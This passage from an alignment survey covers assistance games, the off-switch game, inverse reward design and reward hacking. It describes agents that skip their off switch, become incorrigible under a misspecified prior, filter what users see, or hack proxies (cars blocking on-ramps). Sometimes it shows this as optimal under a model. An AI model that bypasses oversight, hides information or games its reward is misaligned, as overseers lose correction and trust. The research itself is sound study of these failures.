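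Mechergui and Sreedharan propose recovering the user's expectations, which still make sense when the user's picture of the world is wrong. The robot first finds the best policies for R in the user's picture. The user cannot have wanted to avoid a state that any of these policies visits, or have required a visit to a state that any of them skips. Eliminating these leaves one list of states the user may want to avoid and another of states the user may want visited. Both lists usually include states the user doesn't care about.

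The robot then looks for a policy that satisfies both lists in its actual world. A linear program gives each listed state a slack variable, which measures how far the policy falls short on that state, and minimises the total. If the total is zero, the policy satisfies both lists. If not, the robot asks about a state with positive slack, for example "do I need to avoid this?", updates the lists and tries again. The published program requires only that the visits to a wanted state plus the slack be at least zero, which is true of every policy, so a working version needs a small positive minimum.

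The tests used five kinds of grid world in which the user's beliefs about the world were slightly wrong, such as a maze with passages the user didn't know about. Mechergui and Sreedharan compared their method with a simplified form of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each kind.

| Grid world | Size | Questions asked | Time in seconds | Expectations broken by inverse reward design |
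|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The new method is designed never to return a policy that breaks an expectation. The comparison favours it, however, because inverse reward design could not ask questions and was tested in a simplified version. That version did not infer a distribution over possible rewards, as the method usually does, but gave high rewards to one list of states and negative rewards to the other. A third method, which does ask questions, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. The new method asked few questions relative to the number of states, at most about 14 for 121 states. But a program supplied the answers, so the tests do not show whether people could answer such questions reliably.

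Both methods also assume that the robot knows how the user pictures the world, which may be harder to find out than the goal. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption. The robot starts with a set of pictures the user might have, and does not know which one the user actually has.

Tulli and colleagues give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. The tourist believes that every route crosses the river and passes through the centre, and so sees no need to ask for either. The metro route reaches the museum but misses the landmarks that the tourist was looking forward to. Tulli and colleagues define a bottleneck as a state that every route to the goal must pass through. They assume that the user's unstated wishes are among the bottlenecks in the user's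 own model of the world.

The robot collects the bottlenecks from all the possible pictures and works out which combinations it can achieve. It then plans its questions to minimize their expected number, assuming "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Tulli and colleagues prove that it should first ask about any bottleneck it can't reach at all. If the answer is yes, the robot cannot satisfy the user and stops asking. If the answer is no, it has ruled out a bottleneck it would have had to ask about eventually.

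On four-by-four grids, this strategy needed 2.0–3.3 questions, while asking about every bottleneck took 3.7–4.8. In three of the four kinds of eight-by-eight grid, the strategy needed about 3.2 questions instead of 11.6. Each setting had only three trials, and some of the differences on six-by-six grids were not statistically significant. The calculation took more than five minutes on the largest grids. Tulli and colleagues had not yet tested the method with people.

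In all three methods, the robot keeps asking questions until it is certain that it can or cannot satisfy the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a less demanding rule, under which a household robot weighs the value of another answer against the reward it expects from acting now.

### A robot that adapts to its teammate

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people benefit when a robot adopts their priorities. In a video game, each participant had 25 minutes to guide a soldier through a search of 40 sites in a town. Before each site, a drone reported the chance of an armed threat, the robot advised whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, and the participant made the final choice. Deploying the vehicle took about 15 seconds, and meeting a threat without it reduced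 health by five points. There were threats at 23 of the sites.

In this experiment, X and Y are the same two features, health lost and time lost. The person's utility is assumed to be

U = −w · (health lost) − (1 − w) · (time lost),

and the robot's reward R has the same form with its own weight. Structural alignment holds by construction, so functional alignment depends mainly on the weight. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) argues that matching the rewards is enough to guarantee alignment here, because the robot and the person choose from the same actions. They would also need the same beliefs, though, and the robot had prior information about the threats that the participant lacked.

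Bhat and colleagues' simulations show how much the weight on health, w, can matter. An unprotected encounter with a threat reduces health by 10 units, and using the vehicle adds 10 units of time. Suppose the chance of a threat is 0.7. For a person with w = 0.7, the weighted loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 with the vehicle and 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.9 on average without it, so this person prefers the vehicle. A robot with w = 0.5 calculates losses of 5 and 3.5, and advises against using the vehicle.

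Each participant completed three missions, each with a different version of the robot, in varying order. The "non-learner" assumed that the participant shared its weight. The "non-adaptive learner" estimated the participant's weight and used it to predict their choices, but still based its advice on its own. The "adaptive learner" adopted the weight it had estimated.

The robot learned from whether participants took its advice. In its model, a person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise tends to choose the action they prefer. In the example above, suppose trust is 0.4 and the robot advises going without the vehicle. Under the simulation's settings, a person with w = 0.7 rejects this advice about 52% of the time, and a person with w = 0.3 less than 0.5% of the time. A single rejection raises the odds of the higher weight relative to the lower one more than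 a hundredfold. An acceptance favours the lower weight by only about two to one, since people may accept just because they trust the robot.

The participants were 24 students at the University of Michigan. The table shows their average results.

| Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0–1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
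| Advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Willingness to rely on the robot (1–7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adapting clearly improved trust. Participants also felt less frustrated with the adaptive learner and thought they were performing better. But actual performance, the measure closest to U, did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The performance score adds up the health and time remaining at the end, weighted by the priorities each participant stated before the mission. With 24 participants and such varied scores, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

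Bhat and colleagues suggest that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they made much the same choices whatever the robot advised. If so, the adaptive learner agreed with people more often because it had learned what they were going to do anyway, and its better-aligned advice had little chance to improve the outcome.

The benefit to trust also depended on what information the robot had at the start. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi, Lyons and Yang, 2023) reports two experiments with 54 participants in total. Adapting increased trust in the experiment where the robot began with no information about people's weights, but improved neither trust nor performance in the one where it began with an estimate of typical weights from earlier data. Most people probably put health first in this task, so a good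 estimate of the average may leave little for personal adaptation to correct. People's priorities might differ more in other tasks.

Trust is also an unreliable sign of alignment, because people may judge advice by how it turned out. In one of the simulations, both the person and the robot were extremely averse to risk, and trust was generally low even though their weights matched. Suppose both have w = 0.95 and the chance of a threat is 0.3. Using the vehicle carries a penalty of 0.5 and going without carries an average penalty of 2.85, so the robot is right to recommend the vehicle. But at seven sites in ten there is no threat, and the simulated person sees that going without would have carried no penalty and counts the recommendation as a failure by the robot. Because the person makes the final choice, this loss of trust can lead them to reject advice that is correct by their own utility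 function.

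## Acting when the user's utility is unknown

When designers build a reward by direct assessment, they set R before the agent starts work, and any mistake in R remains. The planning robots that asked questions and the search robot that learned its teammate's priorities already departed from this approach. In the general form of their method, the agent's payoff is the user's utility U, but the agent is uncertain what U is. The agent then has no objective separate from the user's, but it can still be wrong about what the user wants.

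### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a game, later called an assistance game. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour by assuming that the person acts well according to that function. In the game, the user also knows that the agent is watching.

The game starts with a random draw of a state of the world and a parameter θ, which fixes the user's utility. The user and the robot both know the probabilities, but only the user sees θ. At each step, both observe the state, choose actions and see what the other did. They then receive the same payoff, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The robot's goal is for the user to get what they want, so if θ makes that coffee, the robot aims to get the user coffee without wanting any for itself.

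The solution is an optimal policy pair, one policy for each player, with the highest expected payoff. The two players could do no better if they agreed on their policies before the user learned θ. Real users make no such agreement, so the optimal pair does not settle how an agent should treat an actual person.

Cooperative games with private information on both sides are extremely hard to solve. An assistance game is easier because only θ is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, in which each hidden state combines a world state and a value of θ. With 100 world states and 10 candidate utilities, there are 1,000 hidden states. The agent needs to remember only the current world state and its probabilities for θ, rather than the whole history.

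In one example, a user and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The user first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, a user working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the user 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 from the robot's work. In the optimal pair of policies, the user makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a user who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. A good user thus chooses actions partly to teach the robot, and an agent that assumes the user is only doing the task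 will misread those actions.

After the user's turn, the robot can learn nothing more about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot then does best by acting as if the average value of θ under its beliefs were the true one. Uncertainty about utility makes an agent more cautious or more inquisitive only if the agent can still learn about that utility.

### Why an uncertain agent leaves its off switch alone

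*The Off-Switch Game* applies this to an agent that the user may want to stop. The agent is considering one action. It can take the action at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off; or announce the action and wait for the user to decide. Suppose the agent believes that the action is worth +4 to the user with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, and that the user knows which value is correct.

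| The agent's choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let the user decide | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 |

The agent gains 2.0 by waiting, which is exactly the expected harm that the user prevents. In general, the incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0},

where U is the utility of the action and π(U) is the probability that the user lets it go ahead. With a rational user, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain comes from the connection between U and the user's choice. If lightning hit the switch half the time whatever the action was worth, waiting would yield only 0.2.

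Now suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability p. Good actions go ahead with probability 1 − p and bad ones with probability p, so waiting is worth

2.4(1 − p) − 2.0p = 2.4 − 4.4p.

Waiting beats acting at once only while p is below about 0.45. (The paper uses a more realistic user, who makes fewer errors when more is at stake.) The surer the agent is that the action is good, the fewer errors it tolerates. If it believes that the action is good with probability 0.95, it waits only if p is below about 0.06, and if it is certain, it acts whenever the user has any chance of error. Acting without waiting is sometimes right, as with a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to nursery, which should not offer the child an off switch.

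*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the agent learns from the user's messages. If the user is not fully rational, the agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the user's utility. Making the agent more uncertain than its evidence justifies, so that it leaves the switch alone, also makes it worse at choosing which action to propose. In simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, the user did best when the agent's uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more harm when the agent had more actions to choose from.

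The result covers one decision, with the user as the agent's only source of information. An agent with another source might disable the switch, learn more and then decide. The game also has no penalty for asking the user. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 2.0, and a car about to change lanes may not have time to wait.

Similar reasoning applies to orders in general. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows their orders exactly. Some disobedience is then in the user's interest, provided the robot's inference is sound.

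### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Most designers write down a reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should treat this reward as evidence about U instead of as a definition of U. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, driving on dirt and avoiding grass where possible. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't mention, and drives into it.

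The key assumption is that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. The probability that Alice writes a particular reward is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the true utility of the behaviour that this reward produces on her test maps and β measures her skill as a designer. The robot uses the reward she wrote to infer which utilities she might have had.

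If Alice preferred grass to dirt, her reward would have produced poor routes on her own maps, so the robot concludes that she probably does not. But her maps contain no lava, so a utility that penalises lava explains her reward as well as one that ignores it. Seeing the reward therefore does not change the robot's beliefs about lava.

This uncertainty alone doesn't change the robot's route. If lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its average value is 0, and a robot that maximises expected utility drives through it as if it were harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot risk-averse. The robot samples plausible utilities and picks the route that does best under the worst of them.

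Using the worst case creates a new problem, because adding a constant to a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged but can change which case is worst. Suppose route A is worth 5 under one candidate utility and 1 under another, while route B is worth 3 under both. B has the better worst case. If we add 10 to both routes under the second candidate, A is worth 5 and 11, B is worth 3 and 13, and A now has the better worst case. The robot therefore needs a common reference point for the candidate utilities. In the experiments, the best one was the average behaviour that Alice's reward produced on her test maps.

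In the experiments, the training grid maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when lava had no label and the only information about each square was 50 numbers. The task became much harder for both robots when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as a target.

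Caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold that Alice never thought of. A robot that always plans for the worst case turns down gambles its user would accept, so it is not functionally aligned even if its beliefs are right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer about doubtful cases to work better.

### When the true utility is not among the candidates

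All these methods begin with a set of candidate utilities. If the true one is missing, no evidence can add it, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

If the designers of the agent with the off switch leave out every utility under which its action is harmful, the agent becomes certain that the action is worth +4. If it also thinks the user errs 10% of the time, it values waiting at 3.6 and acting at 4, so it acts. Under the original probabilities, the expected value to the user is 0.4 for acting and 1.96 for waiting. If the user reached the switch, the agent would attribute this to error. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs scenarios in which a programmer's mistake in the set of reward functions removes the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues that obedience should depend on one small component that engineers can verify, rather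 than on the whole prior being correct.

An agent that is uncertain about U therefore still needs the structural check. Suppose a car considers only utilities that depend on speed and the gap ahead, but its passenger dislikes being jolted. When the passenger complains after each hard stop, the car can only conclude that the passenger wants longer gaps, and it may brake harder to provide them. The car keeps learning from the complaints, but none of the utilities it considers includes jolting. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation, proves a similar result for robots that take orders. If a robot's model omits something the person cares about, the robot may keep making suboptimal choices indefinitely.

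The assumed form of the utility function can also exclude the user's true utility. Inverse Reward Design assumed that utility is a weighted sum of features. If the robot's only features were the amounts of red, green and blue in the terrain, probably no weighted sum of them would rank dirt, grass and lava correctly.

### When the agent misjudges how the user chooses

To learn from behaviour, an agent needs a model of how utility leads to choices. In the simplest model, the user always takes the best action. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that if the user departs from this model at all, the agent may learn a reward that is wrong in ways that matter. The Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely but never certain, tolerates many kinds of departure from it.

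An agent can misjudge how noisy the user's choices are and still rank policies correctly. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of each choice depends on utility divided by the noise level, so an agent that assumes twice the true noise infers utilities twice as large. Doubling every utility doesn't change how policies rank. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the same holds for any error in the assumed noise level.

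That reassurance applies to an agent that knows the user's whole policy. An agent that has seen only a few choices becomes too sure of the user's preferences if it overrates the user's rationality. Suppose a car starts out undecided about whether its passenger prefers the slow lane or the fast one, and the passenger picks the slow lane once. If the car assumes that passengers choose wrongly 1% of the time, it puts the odds at 99 to 1 for the slow lane and has little reason to ask. If passengers really choose wrongly 30% of the time, the odds should be only 7 to 3.

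Assuming that the user is perfectly rational can also limit what an agent learns about the user's utility. In navigation experiments in their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot served its user best when it expected moderately rational behaviour. When it expected perfect moves, it could not distinguish between the many utilities that share the same best path, and it learned nothing from moves it expected to be random.

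*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that for a wide class of user models, including the Boltzmann model, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can make the learned reward badly wrong. This is because the agent cannot tell from behaviour whether the user's reward contains a potential-based bonus of the kind described by Ng, Harada and Russell. Such a bonus cancels at the correct discount factor but not at a slightly different one, and because the potentials can be arbitrarily large, so can the remaining error. The same holds for small errors about how actions change the world.

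The agent may also be wrong about which options the user had. A passenger who takes the slow lane because the fast one looks closed has not shown a preference for slow lanes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies these mistakes and finds that some are harmless on average, while others clearly affect the robot's performance.

### When the agent and the user know different things

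In the off-switch game, the user knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational user.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the agent knows whether the available code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

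| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user's best policy is to stop the code on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, for an average utility of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest the two can achieve. The agent knows that legacy code is fairly safe, but it can convey this to the user only by running the code.

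Garber and colleagues also state when the agent can always defer. Write S for the state of the world. The condition is

O(agent) ⟂ S | O(user),

which means that once we know what the user observed, the agent's observations tell us nothing more about the state. Like structural alignment, it is a conditional independence condition, but it concerns what the user observes, not what the agent's reward depends on. If the roles are reversed and the user's observations add nothing to the agent's, the agent never needs to defer.

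Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the agent defer less. In a second version of the example, the agent always waits when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the user sees the full number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the agent has to run one kind of code without asking to achieve it. Letting the agent send messages can have the same effect. If it can report everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair in which it always defers. If it can't, allowing one more message can turn an agent that always waits into one that hardly ever does.

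An agent that shares its user's goals may even restrict what the user sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, identify three reasons for this:

- The agent knows something it cannot say. A user asks for a list of available versions of a program, and the agent hides those that will not work with the user's other software.
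- The agent wants to learn a preference. It makes a choice between two similar computers look like a choice between two different kinds, to see which kind the user picks.
- The user makes mistakes. A short summary that says only which of two commands is better can serve the user better than a full manual that also says by how much.

In the third case, the user surprisingly does better with the summary than with the manual, even though the summary contains strictly less information. The worse command is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. After reading the summary, the user compares an average of 4 with 0, and a Boltzmann user with a noise level of 1 gets an expected utility of about 3.93. After reading the manual, the same user compares either 7 with 0, which is easy, or 1 with 0, which they get wrong 27% of the time, so their expected utility drops to about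 3.86.

Emmons and colleagues do not call this deception, because a user who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate beliefs. A user who knows that the agent hides incompatible versions learns more from the filtered list than from the full one. But a user who does not know the policy would find it hard to tell helpful filtering from manipulation. Emmons and colleagues prove that free and unlimited communication in both directions removes the first two reasons, but they doubt that real people and agents will always understand each other well enough.

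### Solving assistance games at scale

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with only about ten or twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a Minecraft-based building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the user sees the plan of the house to be built. Each block correctly placed or removed earns both the user and the assistant a point, and each mistake loses them a point.

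PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, could build a house from a known plan, but when the plan was unknown, even its best variant built only 7% of the house. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses are wrong and lose points, so it learns to do nothing. One variant rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which Laidlaw and colleagues warn could be dangerous because such an assistant gains by keeping the user from placing blocks.

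In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the user will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare the assistant's options. In simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to predict what users do, and with a version of that assistant tuned further to imitate a human expert.

| Assistant | Blocks the user placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built |
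|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the user | 240 | 2% |
| Imitates an expert | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, it removed others.

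The result depended on a good model of the user. Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight models and scored each on its error in predicting real players' actions. The two that assumed near-optimal play scored 12.2 and 6.9 and built far faster than people do. Models that imitated recorded players scored about 2 but built too slowly. The model they chose combines imitation with planning. It predicted players' actions well, built at about their speed, and needed only 18 recorded sessions from five players. For language models, they suggest treating a conversation as an assistance game in which a simulated user has a hidden task and a second model judges whether the assistant completed it.

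AssistanceZero has no guarantee, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves one for a simpler game, in which the user's preference may change every round and both players learn as they go. With ten possible preferences and five actions per player, there are about 30 billion policy pairs. The paper's algorithms avoid searching them all and approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward the best fixed pair would have received. No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would give fast randomised methods for many problems that most experts believe have none.

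The assistant learns slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the average shortfall from the 63% mark takes sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if the user and the assistant share a code from the start. The assistant also has to see the payoff after every round, so a car that cannot sense whether its passenger is calm would have to ask the passenger to score each ride.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games that an agent can solve exactly and quickly. In their example, a person and a robot each add one block to a half-built structure. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2, but the person wants that shape and places a block at the side. A literal robot, which assumes that people act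 as if alone, reasons that someone building the tall shape would also place a block there half the time. It therefore raises the probability only to 1/3 and puts its own block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds the side block. The person gets the tall shape either way, and this holds whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below 1/3, however rational it takes the person to be.

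A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is choosing a block in order to be understood. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have made that clear by starting on top, so if the first block goes at the side, the robot is certain that the person wants the wide shape. The method works exactly when the person can signal each goal with a different action without losing any utility. Its running time grows linearly with the number of goals and the number of actions available to each player.

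The pragmatic robot does rely on the person knowing the code. If the initial probabilities are accurate, the chances of getting the right shape are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Person signals | 80% | 100% |

A person who wants the tall shape but isn't trying to signal starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong thing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot still gives people more control, because their actions make more difference to what it does. That is true, but a person who doesn't know the code can't use that control. The dissertation on the principal-agent problem shows the same weakness in a game where the user's actions are only messages. Performance can be arbitrarily poor if the robot decodes them differently from how the user encodes them.

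## How much the user loses when the conditions hold only approximately

Whether designers assess a reward in advance or let the agent infer the user's utility, some of the numbers will be slightly wrong. Suppose structural alignment holds, so the correct reward is E[U | x]. If the agent's reward is within ε of that value at every x, the user loses at most 2ε in expected utility from any single decision.

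At worst, the reward is ε too high for the agent's chosen action and ε too low for the user's favourite action. The agent only chooses an action whose reward is at least as high as the favourite's, so the favourite can be worth at most 2ε more to the user. In the first braking example, braking was worth 8.2 to the passenger and cruising 6.2, so the car still brakes if every reward is wrong by less than 1.

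Structural alignment can also fail by a small amount. If the observation and action still shift the user's expected utility by up to δ once x is known, the bound on the user's loss becomes 2(ε + δ). In the example where braking itself upset the passenger, the car overrated braking by 4 at either gap and rated cruising correctly. Subtracting 2 from every reward would not change the car's choice, but it would then overrate braking by 2 and underrate cruising by 2, so the bound is 4, while the passenger actually lost 2.

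The car can repeat the error at every step of a drive. With a discount factor γ, the losses add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 if ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. When each step is worth between 0 and 1, the whole drive can be worth up to 100, so a loss of 2 is only 2% of that maximum. But it is also twice the most that any single step can be worth, so the bound does not rule out one very bad moment.

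These bounds assume that the agent has accurate beliefs and, more importantly, that someone knows the largest error at any x. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) finds that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so no useful ε exists.

### Why a small average error promises little

Designers more often know a reward's average error on training data. Suppose a reward is correct in 999 out of 1,000 equally common situations and too high by 10 in the other. Its average error is only 0.01, but a policy that always reaches that one situation has an average error of 10. In general, if no situation is more than C times as common under a policy as in the training data, the policy's average error is at most C times the training average. In this example C is 1,000, which gives a bound of 10. Optimisation tends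 to increase C because it steers the policy towards situations where the reward is too high.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. If it keeps trying to leave, it eventually reaches an intermediate state worth −1. From there it can go on to a goal worth a large amount, after which it returns to the common state, or it can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

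Suppose the goal is worth 20 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A round trip then takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1 because it leads to something good. The round trip scores 0.21 per step under this proxy, but staying in the intermediate state scores 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there permanently and loses 1 at every step, the worst average possible. An agent making round trips would visit that state only once every 102 steps, so the designer would have measured an average error of just 0.02 per step.

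People easily make this mistake when they compare short clips of behaviour, because they prefer clips that end in a promising state. Van Roy describes an agent trained on such comparisons in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stalled at the top of the ladder. A newer model of people's choices is meant to avoid this by separating the rewards within a clip from the value of the state in which it ends.

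Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a more general result. In their continuous model, a state of the world is a point in a bounded space, and people's values and the agent's values are continuous functions that score each state between 0 and 1. Researchers test the agent on sampled states and approve it if the two scores differ by more than α on less than a share β of them. However small α and β are, some agent that passes this test would, with unlimited optimising power, bring about the state people value least. Cross and colleagues construct such an agent by copying the human values almost everywhere and adding a spike at the worst state, thin enough that sampling almost never lands on it.

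The spike requires values to change arbitrarily fast between neighbouring states. Suppose the world has one dimension, the researchers sample it uniformly, and neither function can change by more than 5 per unit of distance. If the functions differ by more than 0.01 on less than 1% of states, they can't differ by more than 0.01 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.11 anywhere. The first bound then limits the loss to 0.22. In ten dimensions the same argument gives no useful bound, because a cube with sides of 0.63 takes up 1% of the space, which leaves room for a wide spike.

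### When the reward omits something the user cares about

Omitting a feature from the agent's reward causes systematic errors. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a user who wants more of several features and an agent whose reward includes only some of them. Their main assumption is that all the features draw on limited resources, so once these are used up, the agent can raise one feature only by lowering another.

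Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the reward counts only the first two. The squares of the four levels can total at most 100, and no level can fall below 0. Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, it may pass through the best possible state, 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility is 20. But its reward is still rising there, so it continues to about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, where utility is only 14.1.

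The omitted features end at their minimum because, if one of them were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on a rewarded feature and score more. It would do this no matter how small the gain in score or how large the user's loss.

A loss from 16 to 14.1 is small. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which losses are unlimited. It requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which roughly follows if every feature has diminishing returns. If a feature can also fall low enough, fully optimising any proxy that omits it eventually pushes utility below any given level. In the example, the floor at 0 prevents this.

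The assumption of a shared resource is a strong one for a car. A car rewarded only for speed has reason to sacrifice comfort on bends, where comfort limits speed, but no reason to make the cabin cold unless heating uses power that could make the car go faster. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that controls a whole budget.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the agent keep the features omitted from the reward at their current levels. Any increase in the reward then also increases the user's utility, provided the reward values the included features as the user would at those levels. But the agent has to protect features that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to be hard to do reliably.

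The second remedy is for the user to revise the reward at regular intervals. This doesn't help against the worst possible agent, which might ruin an omitted feature for a tiny gain before the first review, so the user's only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent wastes no resources. The user should then reward the features that add the most utility per unit of resource. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement each add 0.5 per unit and the other two about 0.07, so the user should reward the first two. When all four features are at 5, each adds 0.1, and the user should stop the system. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for the user to notice in time. If the user combines the remedies by rewarding only the most and least valuable features at each review while the agent holds the rest fixed, the process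 converges to the best state.

A reward that includes every feature can still fail the user if it weighs them wrongly. Suppose the recommender's reward counts all four features but puts nearly all the weight on revenue. The levels then approach 10, 0, 0 and 0, which are worth only 10, less than if the reward left out two features entirely. Cross and colleagues prove that a reward that increases with every feature can lead to any state in which no feature can rise without another falling. In their example, a restaurant agent trained to value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

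### Proxies that correlate with utility in ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues start from how designers choose proxies. Average speed looks like a good reward for a few automated cars that help to regulate traffic, because higher average speeds ordinarily go with shorter commutes. They call a proxy R "r-correlated" with U if the two have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Here the base policy is a standard model of human driving. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for R gives a lower U than the base policy. When they trained the automated cars on average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved faster, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

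Under this definition, R and U can disagree by any amount in places the base policy never reaches. It therefore matters how far the new policy strays from the base policy, which Laidlaw and colleagues measure by the χ² divergence. To compute it, one divides the new policy's frequency of visits to each state and action by the base policy's, averages this ratio over the new policy's own visits, and subtracts 1. The divergence is 0 if the policies are identical, 1 if the new policy confines itself to half of what the base policy does, in the same proportions, and 99 if it confines itself to a hundredth.

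They prove that

gain in U / σ_U ≥ (1/r) × [gain in R / σ_R − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

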